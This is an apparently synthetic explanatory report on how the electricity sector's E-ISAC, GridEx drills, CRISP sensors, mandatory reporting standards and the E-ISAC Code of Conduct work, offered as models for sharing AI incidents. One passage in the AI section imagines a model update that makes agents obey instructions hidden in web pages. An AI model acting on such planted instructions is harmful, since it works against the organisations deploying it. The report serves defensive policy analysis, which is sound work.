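# The Electricity Information Sharing and Analysis Center and GridEx as models for AI incident sharing and drills

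## The grid reliability body, its information-sharing center and its exercises

North American electric utilities share information about cyber intrusions, sabotage and other threats to their systems through the Electricity Information Sharing and Analysis Center (E-ISAC). The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-governmental body that writes and enforces reliability standards for the high-voltage grid, has operated the center since 1999. Every two years, the E-ISAC runs GridEx, an exercise in which hundreds of organisations practise responding to an attack on the grid. The center and the exercise are possible models for companies that build and use artificial intelligence, many of which depend on the same few underlying systems and could suffer the same failure at the same time.

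### One machine with many owners

Utilities have a physical reason to care about each other's problems, because their lines are connected. The North American grid is made up of an eastern grid, a western grid and one that covers most of Texas, with only a few small links between them. In 2004 the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force counted nearly 3,500 utility organisations and called the whole "one large, interconnected machine". Within each of the three grids, supply has to match demand from moment to moment, and nobody can direct the current down a chosen line. It spreads over every available path, whoever owns the wires. If a line fails, the power it carried shifts at once onto the remaining lines, some of which may belong to a neighbouring company.

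Operators guard against this by following the N-1 criterion, which requires them to run the system so that it can survive the loss of its single most important generator or line. After any such loss, they have at most 30 minutes to make the system able to survive another.

On 14 August 2003 that defence failed in northern Ohio. *August 14th Blackout*, the final report of the joint American and Canadian government task force, describes how the utility FirstEnergy lost three high-voltage lines between 15:05 and 15:41, in an area where it had not kept trees clear of its wires. Each loss loaded the surviving lines more heavily, some to well over 150 per cent of their normal rating. FirstEnergy's alarm system had stopped working, and its operators did not grasp how serious the situation was. At 16:05:57 another line, Sammis-Star, disconnected, and after that no human intervention could have stopped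 the blackout from spreading. Relays disconnect a line when they measure high current and low voltage, the signs of a short circuit. Power surges produced the same readings, so relays disconnected line after line that had no fault. Within seven minutes the blackout had spread across much of the north-eastern United States and into Ontario, an area of about 50 million people. Investigators calculated that FirstEnergy could have prevented the eventual loss of 61,800 megawatts across the region by cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before Sammis-Star failed.

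Part of the problem was that grid operators lacked information their neighbours had. Another Ohio utility, Dayton Power & Light, lost a line that afternoon and did not promptly record the loss in the shared database that NERC kept for this purpose. When the regional coordinator's computer model of the grid stopped producing sensible results, its staff checked the database for missing lines and found no entry. FirstEnergy also assumed that the Sammis-Star line could carry about a fifth more power in an emergency than its neighbours' figures allowed, and the task force could not establish when or why the figures began to differ.

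Cascading failures still cause blackouts, sometimes in new ways. On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, attributes the event to rapidly rising voltage and a chain of generator disconnections, a sequence that had never before led to a blackout on the continental European system. The expert panel that investigated it asked for closer data exchange between the companies involved, among other things.

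The E-ISAC deals with deliberate harm, which did not cause the 2003 or 2025 blackouts. North America's record on such harm is mixed. Manny Cancel, then the center's chief executive, told a House subcommittee that no cyber attack had yet cut off any customer's power in North America (Cancel (2023), in *Examining Emerging Threats to Electric Energy Infrastructure*). But in December 2022 someone shot at two substations in Moore County, North Carolina, and about 42,000 customers lost power during a cold spell.

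### Who writes the rules and who enforces them

Utilities own and run the equipment, and three kinds of body oversee them, as the *ERO Enterprise Map by region* from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) shows. NERC drafts reliability standards in an open process with the industry. FERC, an independent US agency, approves them or directs changes, and an approved standard binds everyone who owns, operates or uses the high-voltage system. Six Regional Entities do much of the checking, through audits, spot checks and investigations of disturbances. They are the Midwest Reliability Organization, the Northeast Power Coordinating Council, the Western Electricity Coordinating Council, ReliabilityFirst, SERC Reliability Corporation and the Texas Reliability Entity. NERC's territory also includes Canada, where governmental authorities oversee it, and a small part of Mexico.

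When a utility violates a standard on security controls, the Regional Entity assesses how much risk the violation created. NERC may then impose a financial or other penalty, and FERC can approve it, change it, send it back or open its own case. FERC notes that a 2005 law allows penalties of up to $1 million a day for a violation. The NERC and Regional Entity personnel who monitor compliance and penalise violations are the enforcement staff, and much of the E-ISAC's design depends on keeping them separate from it. The standards they enforce include the Critical Infrastructure Protection standards, which are mandatory rules on cyber and physical security, so a security incident at a utility can also be a compliance matter.

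The Department of Energy is the electricity sector's designated federal partner on security, or "Sector Risk Management Agency", and works with utilities rather than policing their compliance with NERC's standards. Its industry counterpart is the Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council, a group of utility chief executives and heads of trade associations. According to the *Electricity Sub-Sector Coordinating Council Charter* (2023), the council has 27 members, takes part in the partnership voluntarily and answers to no federal regulator. Its three co-chairs come from investor-owned utilities, public power and rural cooperatives, the three types of utility ownership in the United States. In a national emergency, the council is the main channel between the industry and the federal government. It also organises help between firms. Its April 2026 brochure describes a mutual assistance scheme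 in which more than 190 electricity and gas organisations stand ready to help each other restore computer systems after a serious cyber incident.

### How the center came to sit inside NERC

An information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) is an organisation through which firms in one sector share information about threats. Members report what they have seen. Analysts look for patterns across the reports, remove details that would expose the victim where necessary, and send out warnings. An analyst who sees the same odd login attempt at twenty utilities may have found a coordinated campaign that would look like an isolated anomaly to any one of them.

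The idea of an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) comes from the White House's *Presidential Decision Directive/NSC-63* (PDD-63) of 1998. President Clinton was concerned that power, banking, telecommunications and transport had become automated and interlinked, that private companies owned much of this infrastructure, and that an enemy might attack it instead of the armed forces. He told officials to "strongly encourage" the owners to create their own center, whose design he left to the owners. He suggested as a model the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, which gathers reports from doctors and hospitals it does not control. Under the directive, an ISAC would resemble that agency in having technical expertise and "non-regulatory and non-law enforcement missions".

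PDD-63 describes a single center for all the sectors. Individual sectors instead set up their own, as the think tank CSIS recounts in *Public-Private Partnerships for Critical Infrastructure Protection*, either by founding a new organisation or by giving the role to an existing one. The electricity industry gave it to NERC, the obvious candidate. The industry had formed NERC after the great blackout of 1965 to coordinate the operation of the grid, and since the 1980s NERC had worked with federal agencies on sabotage and terrorism. In September 1998 Energy Secretary Bill Richardson asked NERC to help protect the sector, and the center followed in 1999.

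The E-ISAC started small. Three years after it began, Michehl Gent, then NERC's president, told the Senate that staff worked weekdays, with someone on call at other times, and that encrypted e-mail was their only secure means of communication (Gent (2002), in *Securing Our Infrastructure*). Their job was to receive incident reports that utilities chose to send, help the FBI's infrastructure center analyse them, and pass warnings to any company in the industry that wanted them. The E-ISAC now keeps watch around the clock. Membership is free, and NERC's *E-ISAC Celebrates 25 Years of Cyber and Physical Security Leadership and Collaboration* (2024) puts it at roughly 1,800 organisations, including partners in government and other sectors.

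In 1999 the choice of NERC as host raised little difficulty, because NERC could not punish anyone. Its reliability rules were, in Gent's words, "essentially voluntary". He told the senators that companies held back from sharing because executives feared antitrust suits if they discussed security with competitors, and feared that whatever they gave the government might become public under freedom of information law. He did not list fear of NERC as a reason. But in the same testimony he asked Congress to make reliability rules mandatory and enforceable, and he wanted an industry body to enforce them.

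The task force on the 2003 blackout made 46 recommendations. The first was to make reliability standards mandatory, with penalties, and the forty-second was to confirm NERC's center as the central point for sharing security information. Each is sensible on its own. But after Congress provided for enforceable standards in 2005, NERC became the enforcer and kept the center, so the organisation that asks utilities for candid reports can now also penalise the utilities that report.

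Suppose a utility finds that an intruder entered its network through an account that someone should have closed months ago. Other utilities would benefit from knowing this, since they may have such accounts too, but a lawyer may see sharing it as an admission that the company broke a mandatory standard. The disease-control model in PDD-63 avoided this problem by giving the center no regulatory mission. NERC has instead isolated the E-ISAC from its enforcement staff, under a Code of Conduct that restricts what may pass between them.

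Some utilities are still uneasy about sharing information. Roll Call's *Report Power Grid Needs Better Protection From Cyber Attack* (2014) describes a study by the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington nonprofit, on why power companies were reluctant to share information with one another. Antitrust was still one reason, but by then companies also feared being accused of breaking cybersecurity rules. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission 2.0, a successor to an advisory commission that Congress had created, examined the problem in June 2023. According to the trade publication Utility Dive, it found that company lawyers sometimes advise utilities to withhold information from the E-ISAC, partly because of possible enforcement. Neither finding measures how much information utilities withhold. The commission called the problem "an obstacle without an obvious solution" but did not recommend moving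 the center out of NERC, because it thought the E-ISAC would probably lose funding and relationships that its services depend on.

### GridEx

Information sharing helps only if people know what to do with a warning, and PDD-63 also ordered a programme of simulations for senior officials from government and industry. GridEx, which the E-ISAC has held every two years since 2011, does this for electricity on a much wider scale. In GridEx's two-day distributed play, each organisation runs its own version of a common scenario of cyber and physical attacks, using its own staff and emergency plans. In the one-day executive tabletop, chief executives and senior officials work through the decisions that only they can take. The Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council has a large role in the tabletop and uses it to identify priorities for the whole industry.

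### The question for AI

Electric utilities can suffer the same failure because they bought the same product, even if no fault passes between them. In 2020, for example, attackers hid malicious code in an update to SolarWinds' network-management software, which customers then installed. According to NERC, the compromise affected a quarter of electric utilities, as well as the US government. Physical equipment can also fail together. Where two lines hang from the same towers, one lightning strike can take out both, so in some such places grid engineers plan for a double loss instead of relying on the N-1 criterion.

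AI failures look more like the SolarWinds case than the Ohio one. An AI developer trains or supplies a model. An AI deployer runs that model in a product, a service or an agent (a system that carries out a task over many steps, often by operating other software). A bank, a hospital and a power company may all deploy the same developer's model and connect it to the same third-party tools without dealing with each other. If an update makes the model obey instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page, all three acquire the weakness at the same time. Failures can also spread from system to system, as in the Ohio case, when one company's agent acts on the faulty output of another's. An ecosystem-wide failure is one that affects AI systems run by many organisations, either by spreading between them or by striking them together.

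In such a failure, each deployer might see only a few strange actions by its own agents and mistake them for a local fault. The developer knows what it changed in the model but may not see what the agents did inside its customers' systems. Someone would have to combine this information, which is an ISAC's job, and the companies would need to have practised a response, which is the purpose of GridEx. They would also have to be willing to report, even though a deployer's frank account could give evidence to a regulator, a customer's lawyer or a competitor, and a developer's could reveal a defect in its main product.

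## How threat information reaches the E-ISAC and comes back to utilities

Utilities volunteer much of the E-ISAC's information. Sensors on some of their networks collect more automatically, and mandatory standards require utilities to report certain serious incidents. The E-ISAC's analysts combine all this with what they learn from government agencies and other industries. They then send warnings back to utilities, ranging from posts on a members' website to formal alerts that utilities have to answer.

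### What utilities report by choice

In its 2026 *Information Sharing Guide*, the E-ISAC asks members to voluntarily report anything that looks suspicious, and to do so early, even if they know only part of the story. Cyber reports can cover malware, phishing emails, outsiders scanning a network for weak points, and unexplained attempts to log in through staff remote-access systems. Physical reports can cover strangers photographing a substation, drones overhead, impostors trying to talk their way in, theft, cut wires, and gunfire. The center also wants to hear about odd behavior in grid control software at the time of a physical break-in, since the two may be part of the same attack.

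Organisations shared more than 4,500 physical security incidents with the E-ISAC in 2024, and fewer than 3 per cent of them affected the grid, according to the *2024 Threat Intelligence Year In Review* from NRECA, the trade association of America's rural electric cooperatives. The rest are still worth collecting because together they may reveal a pattern, such as the same car appearing outside substations owned by three different companies.

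A utility can call the E-ISAC's watch staff at any hour during an incident. For routine matters, the center prefers e-mail or its portal, a secure website for members and partners where members can post by name or anonymously. After a cyber incident, analysts want indicators of compromise, which are technical traces such as the internet address an attack came from or the fingerprint of a malicious file. They also ask how and when the intruder got in, which systems were affected and whether the utility has called the police. After a physical incident, they ask about the type and location of the equipment, the cost of the damage, the likely motive and any loss of power.

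Utilities that suffer many physical incidents can report them in bulk, usually in a weekly or monthly spreadsheet. In return, the E-ISAC sends each utility an analysis of how its incidents compare with those of other participants and where its risks may be rising. This gives utilities a selfish reason to report in bulk, whereas an ordinary report mostly helps other companies.

### From a raw report to a warning

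Suppose a utility reports that someone has tried hundreds of passwords on its remote-access system. An E-ISAC analyst can check whether other members have seen the internet address the attempts came from, and whether it appears in data from partners such as the financial services ISAC and the Danish organisation SektorCERT. If it does, the analyst can add what those partners know about the attacker and how to block the attack.

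Before the E-ISAC distributes the result widely, it removes anything that identifies the member, unless the member has explicitly agreed to the disclosure. In this example, removing the victim's name makes little difference, because other utilities only need the address, the technique and the countermeasure. Reports of physical attacks are harder to anonymize, because the location and type of a damaged site may be the most useful details and also identify its owner.

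The E-ISAC then shares the information under the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of colour labels that limit how far a recipient may pass it on. Red information is only for the people who receive it directly. Amber information can go to colleagues and clients who need it to protect themselves, and a stricter version of amber restricts it to the recipient's organisation. Green information can circulate within a community, such as the electricity industry and its partners, but not in public. Information marked "clear" can go to anyone.

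The protocol is a convention that security organisations around the world use, and it depends on recipients respecting it. A red label protects the source but leaves most utilities without a warning. Analysts can often make a report more useful by removing the names, because it can then be shared more widely.

### How warnings go out

Most of the E-ISAC's products appear on the portal. Members can also connect their security software to an automated feed of new indicators and bulletins. For some members, the center produces reports on weaknesses that outsiders can see. Its analysts use public search tools to find a utility's internet-facing systems and check them for outdated software or unsafe settings, so the utility doesn't need to notice a problem first.

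In emergencies, the E-ISAC issues All-Points Bulletins and holds conference calls for the whole industry, often within hours of a major event. Since 2017, it has also run more than 25 workshops in which staff teach utilities to work out which consequences they could not accept and what upgrades would prevent them. The center's chief executive described the bulletins, calls and workshops to a House subcommittee (Ball, 2025, *Testimony of Michael Ball*).

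The most formal warnings are NERC Alerts, which come in three levels. A Level 1 alert gives information and requires no reply. A Level 2 alert recommends specific actions. A Level 3 alert sets out actions that NERC considers essential, and NERC's board must approve it first. Companies that receive a Level 2 or Level 3 alert must report back to NERC on what they have done, but the alert does not oblige them to carry out the measures, as a reliability standard would. Recent security alerts have dealt with the SolarWinds compromise, possible Russian cyber activity and a flaw in Log4j, software built into a vast number of other programs.

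A recent case involving data centers shows how NERC can move from one alert level to the next. The danger was accidental, but the alert process is the same as for an attack. According to NERC's *Board of Trustees Mid-year Meeting* (2026) papers, NERC had been studying events since 2022 in which data centers and similar users suddenly disconnected from the grid. A sudden drop in demand upsets the balance between supply and demand, as a sudden loss of generation does, and the industry's planning studies had not predicted these drops. NERC published a Level 2 alert in September 2025. The replies showed that demand from such users could grow exponentially over the next four years and that the risks called for immediate action. In April 2026 the board approved a Level 3 alert, to be published in early May, that required grid owners, planners and operators to answer questions about their progress.

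NERC used the Level 2 alert partly as a survey, and the answers justified a stronger alert. This approach is sensible for a risk that builds over years, but it would be far too slow for an intruder already inside a network, so the E-ISAC also needs bulletins and calls.

Small utilities receive more warnings than they can use. The American Public Power Association's *Public Power Cybersecurity Information Sharing Report*, now several years old, draws on a survey of the community-owned utilities that the association represents. Many lacked the staff to sort through what the association called a "deluge of threat alerts". Most of the information was raw indicators, which are of little use without software that compares them with a utility's own network records, and many of these utilities had no such software. The association's consultants also found complaints about duplicated, irrelevant and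 out-of-date information.

The E-ISAC now offers automated sharing in a standard format, as the association recommended. But a faster feed of indicators doesn't help a utility that has no system to receive them. The association's other suggestion seems more promising for the smallest utilities, many of which already pool resources through joint action agencies. Such an agency could collect its members' security records, filter the E-ISAC's warnings, and pass on only those that a member can act on.

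### CRISP

A company can voluntarily report an intrusion only if somebody notices it, and skilled intruders try hard to avoid detection. The Cybersecurity Risk Information Sharing Program (CRISP), a partnership between the E-ISAC and the Department of Energy, reduces the need for companies to spot intrusions themselves. Participating companies install devices that collect data about traffic on their business computer networks. Analysts at the E-ISAC and the department's national laboratories search the data for signs of known attackers and for previously unreported patterns.

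The government's part in this matters because some of what it knows about foreign hackers is secret. An intelligence agency that has learned which internet addresses a foreign government uses may be unwilling to publish them, since the attackers would then switch to others. Analysts with security clearances can look for those addresses on a utility's behalf and warn it of a problem without revealing how the government knew. CRISP participants receive both classified and unclassified information, and the E-ISAC posts some of the findings on its portal so that companies outside the program benefit too.

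Participants pay a fee, unlike ordinary members of the E-ISAC, and they keep ownership of their data. Ball told the subcommittee that they serve more than 90 per cent of electricity customers in the United States. The share of utilities taking part could be much smaller, because a few large companies serve a great many customers. Ball asked Congress to keep funding efforts to bring in smaller utilities and oil and gas companies. The sensors also monitor business networks, not the separate systems that operate substations and power plants, so they might miss an attacker who reached those systems by another route.

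The best recent evidence for CRISP is the case of Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group that seeks lasting access to infrastructure that it could later use for disruption. The group is hard to detect because it mostly uses administrative tools already on its victims' computers, which leaves little malware for security software to find. CRISP began reporting on it to participants and the Department of Energy in October 2022. Microsoft and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US civilian cyber defence agency, made the group public in May 2023 and advised searching computer logs for unusual uses of ordinary tools. The E-ISAC used its emergency channels to alert the whole industry to the government and Microsoft findings.

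CRISP participants therefore received the warning about seven months before the public did. Ball, who runs the organisation that manages CRISP, has an interest in presenting it well, but the dates are specific and the lead was long. The dates do not show how much the warning helped. A utility could know that Volt Typhoon existed and still fail to find it among the thousands of legitimate commands its administrators run every day.

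CRISP has had critics. Around 2020 the National Commission on Grid Resilience, a group supported by a non-profit technology firm, called for a new federal agency and an overhaul of how the government passes secret threat information to utilities. Utility Dive quoted one of its members, the retired general Wesley Clark, as saying that CRISP's information was "not fast enough, and it's not detailed enough to take responsive action". NERC replied that it and the E-ISAC shared threats and countermeasures "in near-real time", and pointed to its alerts, bulletins and calls as well as CRISP.

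That reply addressed speed but largely left the complaint about detail unanswered. Yet NERC's president, Jim Robb, had asked the government a year earlier to declassify information faster and to consider giving more people in the industry security clearances, so NERC evidently agreed with Clark about part of the problem, though they differed more over the remedy. Shawn Wallace of the security firm IronNet, who also wanted automatic, real-time sharing, saw no need for another agency to do the E-ISAC's job and warned that more data could make matters worse. He argued that utilities needed "better resolution" on the information already available. The later Volt Typhoon case partly answers Clark's complaint about speed. His complaint about detail is harder to dismiss, because the government's knowledge is valuable when it is secret, and that secrecy limits what the government can tell a utility.

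### What utilities must report

Some incidents are not left to a utility's goodwill. NERC's standards require reports on certain cyber incidents and on a range of physical damage and operating emergencies. The E-ISAC reminds members that a voluntary report does not discharge these duties. NERC's *Joint Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, which it and the Regional Entities filed with CISA in 2022, set out the main rules:

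| Standard | What a utility must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| CIP-008 | A cyber incident that affects grid operations, or that breaches the protected network around important control systems or the systems that guard access to it | One hour after the utility determines that the incident qualifies |
| CIP-008 | An attempt to compromise these systems | End of the next calendar day |
| EOP-004 | Events such as damage to facilities, physical threats, emergency power cuts, major losses of generation or transmission, and loss of control-room monitoring | 24 hours or the end of the next business day, whichever is later |

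Utilities send CIP-008 reports to the E-ISAC and CISA. They must state, as far as they know, what effect the incident had, how the attacker got in or tried to, and how far the intrusion went. If the facts change, the utility has seven days to send an update. A related standard, CIP-003, covers less critical sites and does not require utilities to report mere attempts. Reports under EOP-004 go to NERC and other relevant organisations. NERC's June 2026 board agenda included a new version of EOP-004 that would cover events at "inverter-based resources", mainly solar farms, wind farms and batteries.

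The Department of Energy requires utilities to report electrical emergencies and disturbances on its own form, OE-417. NERC accepts that form under both CIP-008 and EOP-004 so that utilities don't have to describe the same event twice.

Mandatory and voluntary reports can arrive through the same portal, which can cause confusion. When CISA was preparing reporting rules for all critical infrastructure, NERC advised it to make companies state when a report was mandatory. This would help CISA process the reports and enforce its rules. NERC also recommended an automatic confirmation of receipt, so that a company could show it had reported on time. The rules on separation determine who inside NERC may read each kind of report.

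### Why FERC widened the rule, and why few reports followed

The duty to report attempted attacks is fairly new. FERC (2018) explained that the previous version of CIP-008 required a utility to report a cyber incident only if the incident had compromised or disrupted a task needed for reliable operation. Utilities across North America reported no such incidents in 2015 and 2016.

FERC worried that the rule's reporting threshold "may understate the true scope of cyber-related threats", according to Energy Policy Update (2018), a blog on energy regulation. An attacker who breaks into a control network, looks around and leaves has disrupted nothing, but other utilities would still want to know about the intrusion. In July 2018, FERC issued Order No. 848, which directed NERC to extend the reporting duty to intrusions and attempted intrusions, set deadlines based on an incident's severity, and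 publish an anonymous summary every year. The new standard took effect at the start of 2021.

It produced few reports. NERC's *2024 Annual Report on Cyber Security Incidents* (2025) gives two for 2021, eight for 2022, and three each for 2023 and 2024, all below the threshold for a successful or disruptive incident. *NERC: Cyber Event Reports Continued Decline in 2025* (2026), from the trade publication RTO Insider, gives one for 2025, the lowest number on record.

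The three reports from 2024 make these totals look implausibly low as a measure of attempted attacks. In one, a utility's monitoring system raised 20 alerts about failed logins, and the utility suspected a single attacker because the attempts came from addresses in Wyoming and Florida but used the same username. In another, someone bombarded a remote-access system with login attempts, and a second burst about a month later locked some 20 users out of their accounts. In the third, a foreign address probed a network used to control grid equipment until the firewall blocked it. None of the attackers reached the control systems. Anyone who runs a computer network sees events like these every day, so it is hard to believe that a whole continent's utilities had only three in a year.

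Part of the explanation is the standard's limited scope. It covers systems that help run the high-voltage grid, so an intrusion into a separate accounting system does not count. NERC found that the loose definition of an attempted intrusion was another cause. FERC had ordered utilities to report attempts, and NERC's standard let each utility define an "attempt to compromise" because NERC reasoned that suspicious behaviour on one network might be normal on another. After the disappointing first year, NERC and the Regional Entities examined how 25 companies were applying the rule. They found that the standard permitted subjective criteria and that most companies left some of the judgement to their staff.

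A utility that defines an attempt narrowly can therefore follow the rule and report almost nothing. NERC decided to revise the standard again by adding a minimum definition of an attempt, which would still exclude routine scans and phishing e-mails. It expected to send the revision to FERC by the end of 2023, but a team was still drafting it in March 2025.

The lesson NERC drew from this for CISA was that regulators who define an incident too broadly get too many trivial reports, those who define it too narrowly miss attacks that have not yet done damage, and those who let each company choose its own definition cannot compare the results. Anyone who writes a duty to report AI incidents will face the same choice, probably with less agreement about what counts as an incident.

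The record also suggests that mandatory reporting is a poor substitute for voluntary reporting. A utility that reports only what CIP-008 requires will tell the E-ISAC very little, so most of the early signs that analysts need will have to come from voluntary reports and sensors. The ratio of the 4,500 physical incidents to the three mandatory cyber reports in 2024 means little, though, because they are different kinds of event.

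### Members and money

By December 2025 the E-ISAC had more than 1,900 member and partner organisations, about 100 more than NERC had reported a year earlier. Its members account for more than 85 per cent of the electricity meters in North America. Another 22 organisations, including equipment manufacturers and security firms, belong to a program for suppliers. They are useful because a manufacturer may learn of a flaw in its product before any of its customers do, and can help explain how to fix it.

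NERC pays for the E-ISAC mainly out of its general budget. Most of this money comes from annual charges on the companies that supply electricity to consumers, roughly in proportion to how much they deliver. Those companies can pass the cost on to their customers. A utility therefore helps pay for the center even if it never sends in a report, so the E-ISAC doesn't need to sell subscriptions. The main exception is CRISP, which its participants pay for separately.

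NERC's trustees approve the budget each summer, and FERC then makes the final decision. FERC has accepted the 2026 budgets of NERC and the Regional Entities (RTO Insider, *FERC Accepts 2026 ERO Budgets, Approves Waiver*, 2026). The charges give utilities a reason to ask what they get for their money. In July 2026, the American Public Power Association (2026) and two other groups responded to NERC's draft 2027 budget by asking it to prioritize affordability and tie spending to measurable performance. The E-ISAC's performance is hard to measure. It can count its members, its bulletins and the incidents members report, but utilities are paying for warnings that help them stop attacks, and a utility that stops an attack because somebody read a warning in time may never know it was a target.

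## The rules that separate the E-ISAC from compliance enforcement

E-ISAC and enforcement staff at NERC have the same employer and chief executive. NERC describes the E-ISAC as "organizationally isolated" from its enforcement processes, but this isolation consists of rules about what information staff may share and with whom, along with some locked doors. Most of the rules are in the E-ISAC Code of Conduct, and they protect less information than a utility might expect.

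### From a board policy to a Code of Conduct

In February 2012, NERC's management asked its board to approve a short policy to reassure companies that might be wary of reporting to the center, then called the ES-ISAC. The draft in NERC's *Board of Trustees Agenda* (2012) gave the center no part in enforcement and barred its staff from telling enforcement staff, "directly or indirectly", about possible violations they learned of through their work at the center. Management thought NERC could do without this source because it had other ways to find violations, including audits, investigations and utilities' own admissions.

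The draft restricted the center's staff but didn't stop enforcement officials from asking them for information. It also had an emergency exception. If the staff learned that a company's conduct posed an imminent threat to the grid, they could contact anyone they needed to, including the company's senior managers. If that didn't resolve the problem, they had to take it to NERC's General Counsel.

The policy that the Code of Conduct cites, and dates to 8 March 2013, bars E-ISAC staff from passing on information about possible violations. It also bars enforcement staff from obtaining that information from them or trying to. The second ban is important because an auditor who suspects that a utility is hiding an intrusion has an obvious reason to call a colleague at the E-ISAC. A junior analyst will find it easier to refuse if the auditor is breaking a rule by asking.

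NERC adopted the first version of the Code in May 2014 and revised it in 2015 and 2020. The Code goes further than the policy because it restricts whole reports, whatever they contain. Under the policy alone, an analyst has to judge whether a fact points to a violation before mentioning it. Security analysts are not auditors and could easily get this wrong. Under the Code, they may not share a utility's voluntary report with most other people at NERC.

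Version 2.0 of the Code, dated July 2023, extended it to the Regional Entities. The 2020 version already counted their compliance personnel as enforcement staff and barred them from seeking E-ISAC reports. But it required only NERC's own employees to take the training and sign the yearly certificate, and its disciplinary clause mentioned only them. The 2023 version appears to be the latest. In its 2026 guide, the E-ISAC still tells members that the separation covers the enforcement functions of both NERC and the Regional Entities.

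### What counts as Protected Information

The Code's main restrictions apply only to Protected Information. The 2020 version, NERC's *Electricity Information Sharing and Analysis Center Code of Conduct*, defines this as information that a company reports voluntarily to help the E-ISAC identify emerging threats, and that nobody reports to another NERC department or to the government. The definition includes reports from companies that NERC doesn't regulate and reports about equipment outside the high-voltage grid, so a small town's utility gets the same protection as a large transmission company.

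The Code specifically excludes:

- information that a NERC standard, a law, a regulation or a government order requires
- information that utilities must provide on the Department of Energy's form OE-417, in EOP-004 reports or under three named FERC orders
- information that a utility volunteers to NERC's Event Analysis program, which studies disturbances on the grid
- information that emerges from compliance monitoring, whether the utility or somebody else found the problem
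- information that is public, or that goes to another NERC department at the same time

The protection depends on how a fact reaches NERC. An engineer's description of an intrusion is protected if she gives it in a call to the E-ISAC, but not if she e-mails it to the Event Analysis program, even though she volunteers it in both cases. An employee who copies in a second department could therefore remove the protection by accident.

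Read literally, the exclusion for information reported to the government means that a utility that calls the E-ISAC and then the FBI loses the Code's protection for whatever it told both. NERC is unlikely to want this, since the E-ISAC works with government agencies every day. The drafters may have meant only official filings. But a cautious company lawyer would follow the literal wording and might advise the utility to call only one of them.

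NERC's general confidentiality rules still protect information outside the definition. They forbid NERC to disclose a company's confidential information without permission unless the law requires it. But these rules cover everyone at NERC who handles such information, and they do not separate the E-ISAC from the enforcement staff.

### Who may see a report

Most reports are attributed when they reach the E-ISAC, meaning they identify the reporting company, another organisation or the location of particular equipment. A report becomes unattributed when the E-ISAC removes those details. The table shows who may see each kind under the 2020 version of the Code, based on NERC's *Compliance Filing of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation* (2020) to FERC.

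| Who | Attributed | Unattributed | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-ISAC staff | Yes | Yes | For their work at the center |
| NERC's chief executive | Yes | Yes | To oversee the E-ISAC |
| NERC's General Counsel | Yes | Yes | Only to give NERC legal advice |
| Anyone the reporting utility approves | Yes | Yes | The utility must give permission beforehand |
| Anyone authorised under policies of the Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council | Yes | Yes | As those policies provide |
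| NERC's Bulk Power System Awareness department | No | Yes | To follow threats to the grid, if the head of the E-ISAC or a delegate chooses to share |
| NERC's standards staff | No | No | They may see analyses that combine and anonymize reports |
| Enforcement staff | No | No | They may not seek reports, directly or through someone else |

The Bulk Power System Awareness department monitors grid conditions, coordinates communication during large disturbances and runs the NERC Alert program. It could not do this well if the E-ISAC were barred from telling it about an attack in progress. The department has no enforcement duties and can usually do its job without knowing which utility made the report.

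Because the Coordinating Council is in the table, utility executives have some say over who else sees attributed reports. One of the council's committees, made up mostly of senior utility executives, also advises the E-ISAC on how to protect and distribute confidential information. NERC told FERC that this committee only advises and that NERC alone is responsible for running the center.

The rules for standards staff required a harder compromise, because these staff write the mandatory security standards and would write better ones if they knew how recent attacks had worked. In January 2020 FERC asked NERC how the E-ISAC's knowledge fed into the standards, and stressed that it did not want any specific information that companies had submitted. NERC replied that standards staff cannot see individual reports, even unattributed ones. They can read the E-ISAC's public material and trend analyses,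 and consult its experts. NERC also promised that the two groups would meet at least quarterly, and later made the meetings monthly.

The SolarWinds compromise tested this arrangement within a year. According to NERC's *Filing of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation* (2021), E-ISAC analysts discussed the attack with standards staff at their first monthly meeting after it became public, and continued to as they learned more. The analysts could share overall figures for the sector and describe the attackers' methods, the countermeasures, and whether an intruder could have used the malicious update to take control of systems covered by the security standards. But they could not pass on what any utility had volunteered about its own exposure or the damage to its systems. By May 2021 NERC had begun informal discussions but had not decided whether to change the standards in response.

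A utility's report can therefore contribute to a new rule that the utility will later have to obey, even though NERC is not allowed to use the report to punish it. Some companies may see this as a reason to share less. Still, this arrangement seems better than having standards staff write security rules without knowing what attackers do.

### Locks, logs and penalties

Physical and electronic barriers reinforce the Code's rules on sharing. Under the 2020 version, staff need a keycard to enter the E-ISAC's operations room. A safe in the room holds the keys to the cabinets of sensitive documents, and only E-ISAC staff know the combination. The head of the center has a locked office. Only E-ISAC staff and designated IT staff have unrestricted access to the members' portal.

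The IT staff can open every attributed report even though they are not among the people who may receive them. This small gap in the scheme is probably unavoidable, because any computer system needs administrators. Like other NERC employees, the IT staff may not pass Protected Information they receive to colleagues outside the E-ISAC unless the Code allows it.

The head of the E-ISAC, or a delegate, keeps an electronic log of all attributed information that leaves the center. If a utility suspected that enforcement staff had learned what was in its report, an investigator could use the log to see who had received the report through authorised channels. The log would not show whether someone had disclosed the report in conversation. The 2020 text does not require NERC to show a utility the log or to tell it about a breach.

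All NERC employees, including enforcement staff, must take training on the Code every year and certify in writing that they have read and understood it. Anyone who realises that they have broken it must tell the General Counsel immediately. The General Counsel investigates alleged breaches, and NERC may not retaliate against an employee who complains in good faith. Penalties go up to dismissal, but in the 2020 version they applied only to employees who broke the Code wilfully or knowingly failed to report their own breach. An analyst who has accidentally disclosed a name is more likely to report it if she won't lose her job for the mistake.

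These penalties apply to the person who leaks, and the 2020 text has no rule about what happens to the leaked information. Suppose an analyst improperly tells an auditor about an intrusion at a utility, and the auditor then inspects the utility and finds a violation. American criminal courts often exclude evidence that the police obtained unlawfully, but the Code has no equivalent, so the utility might still have to pay a penalty for the violation even if the analyst were dismissed.

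### One report, followed through

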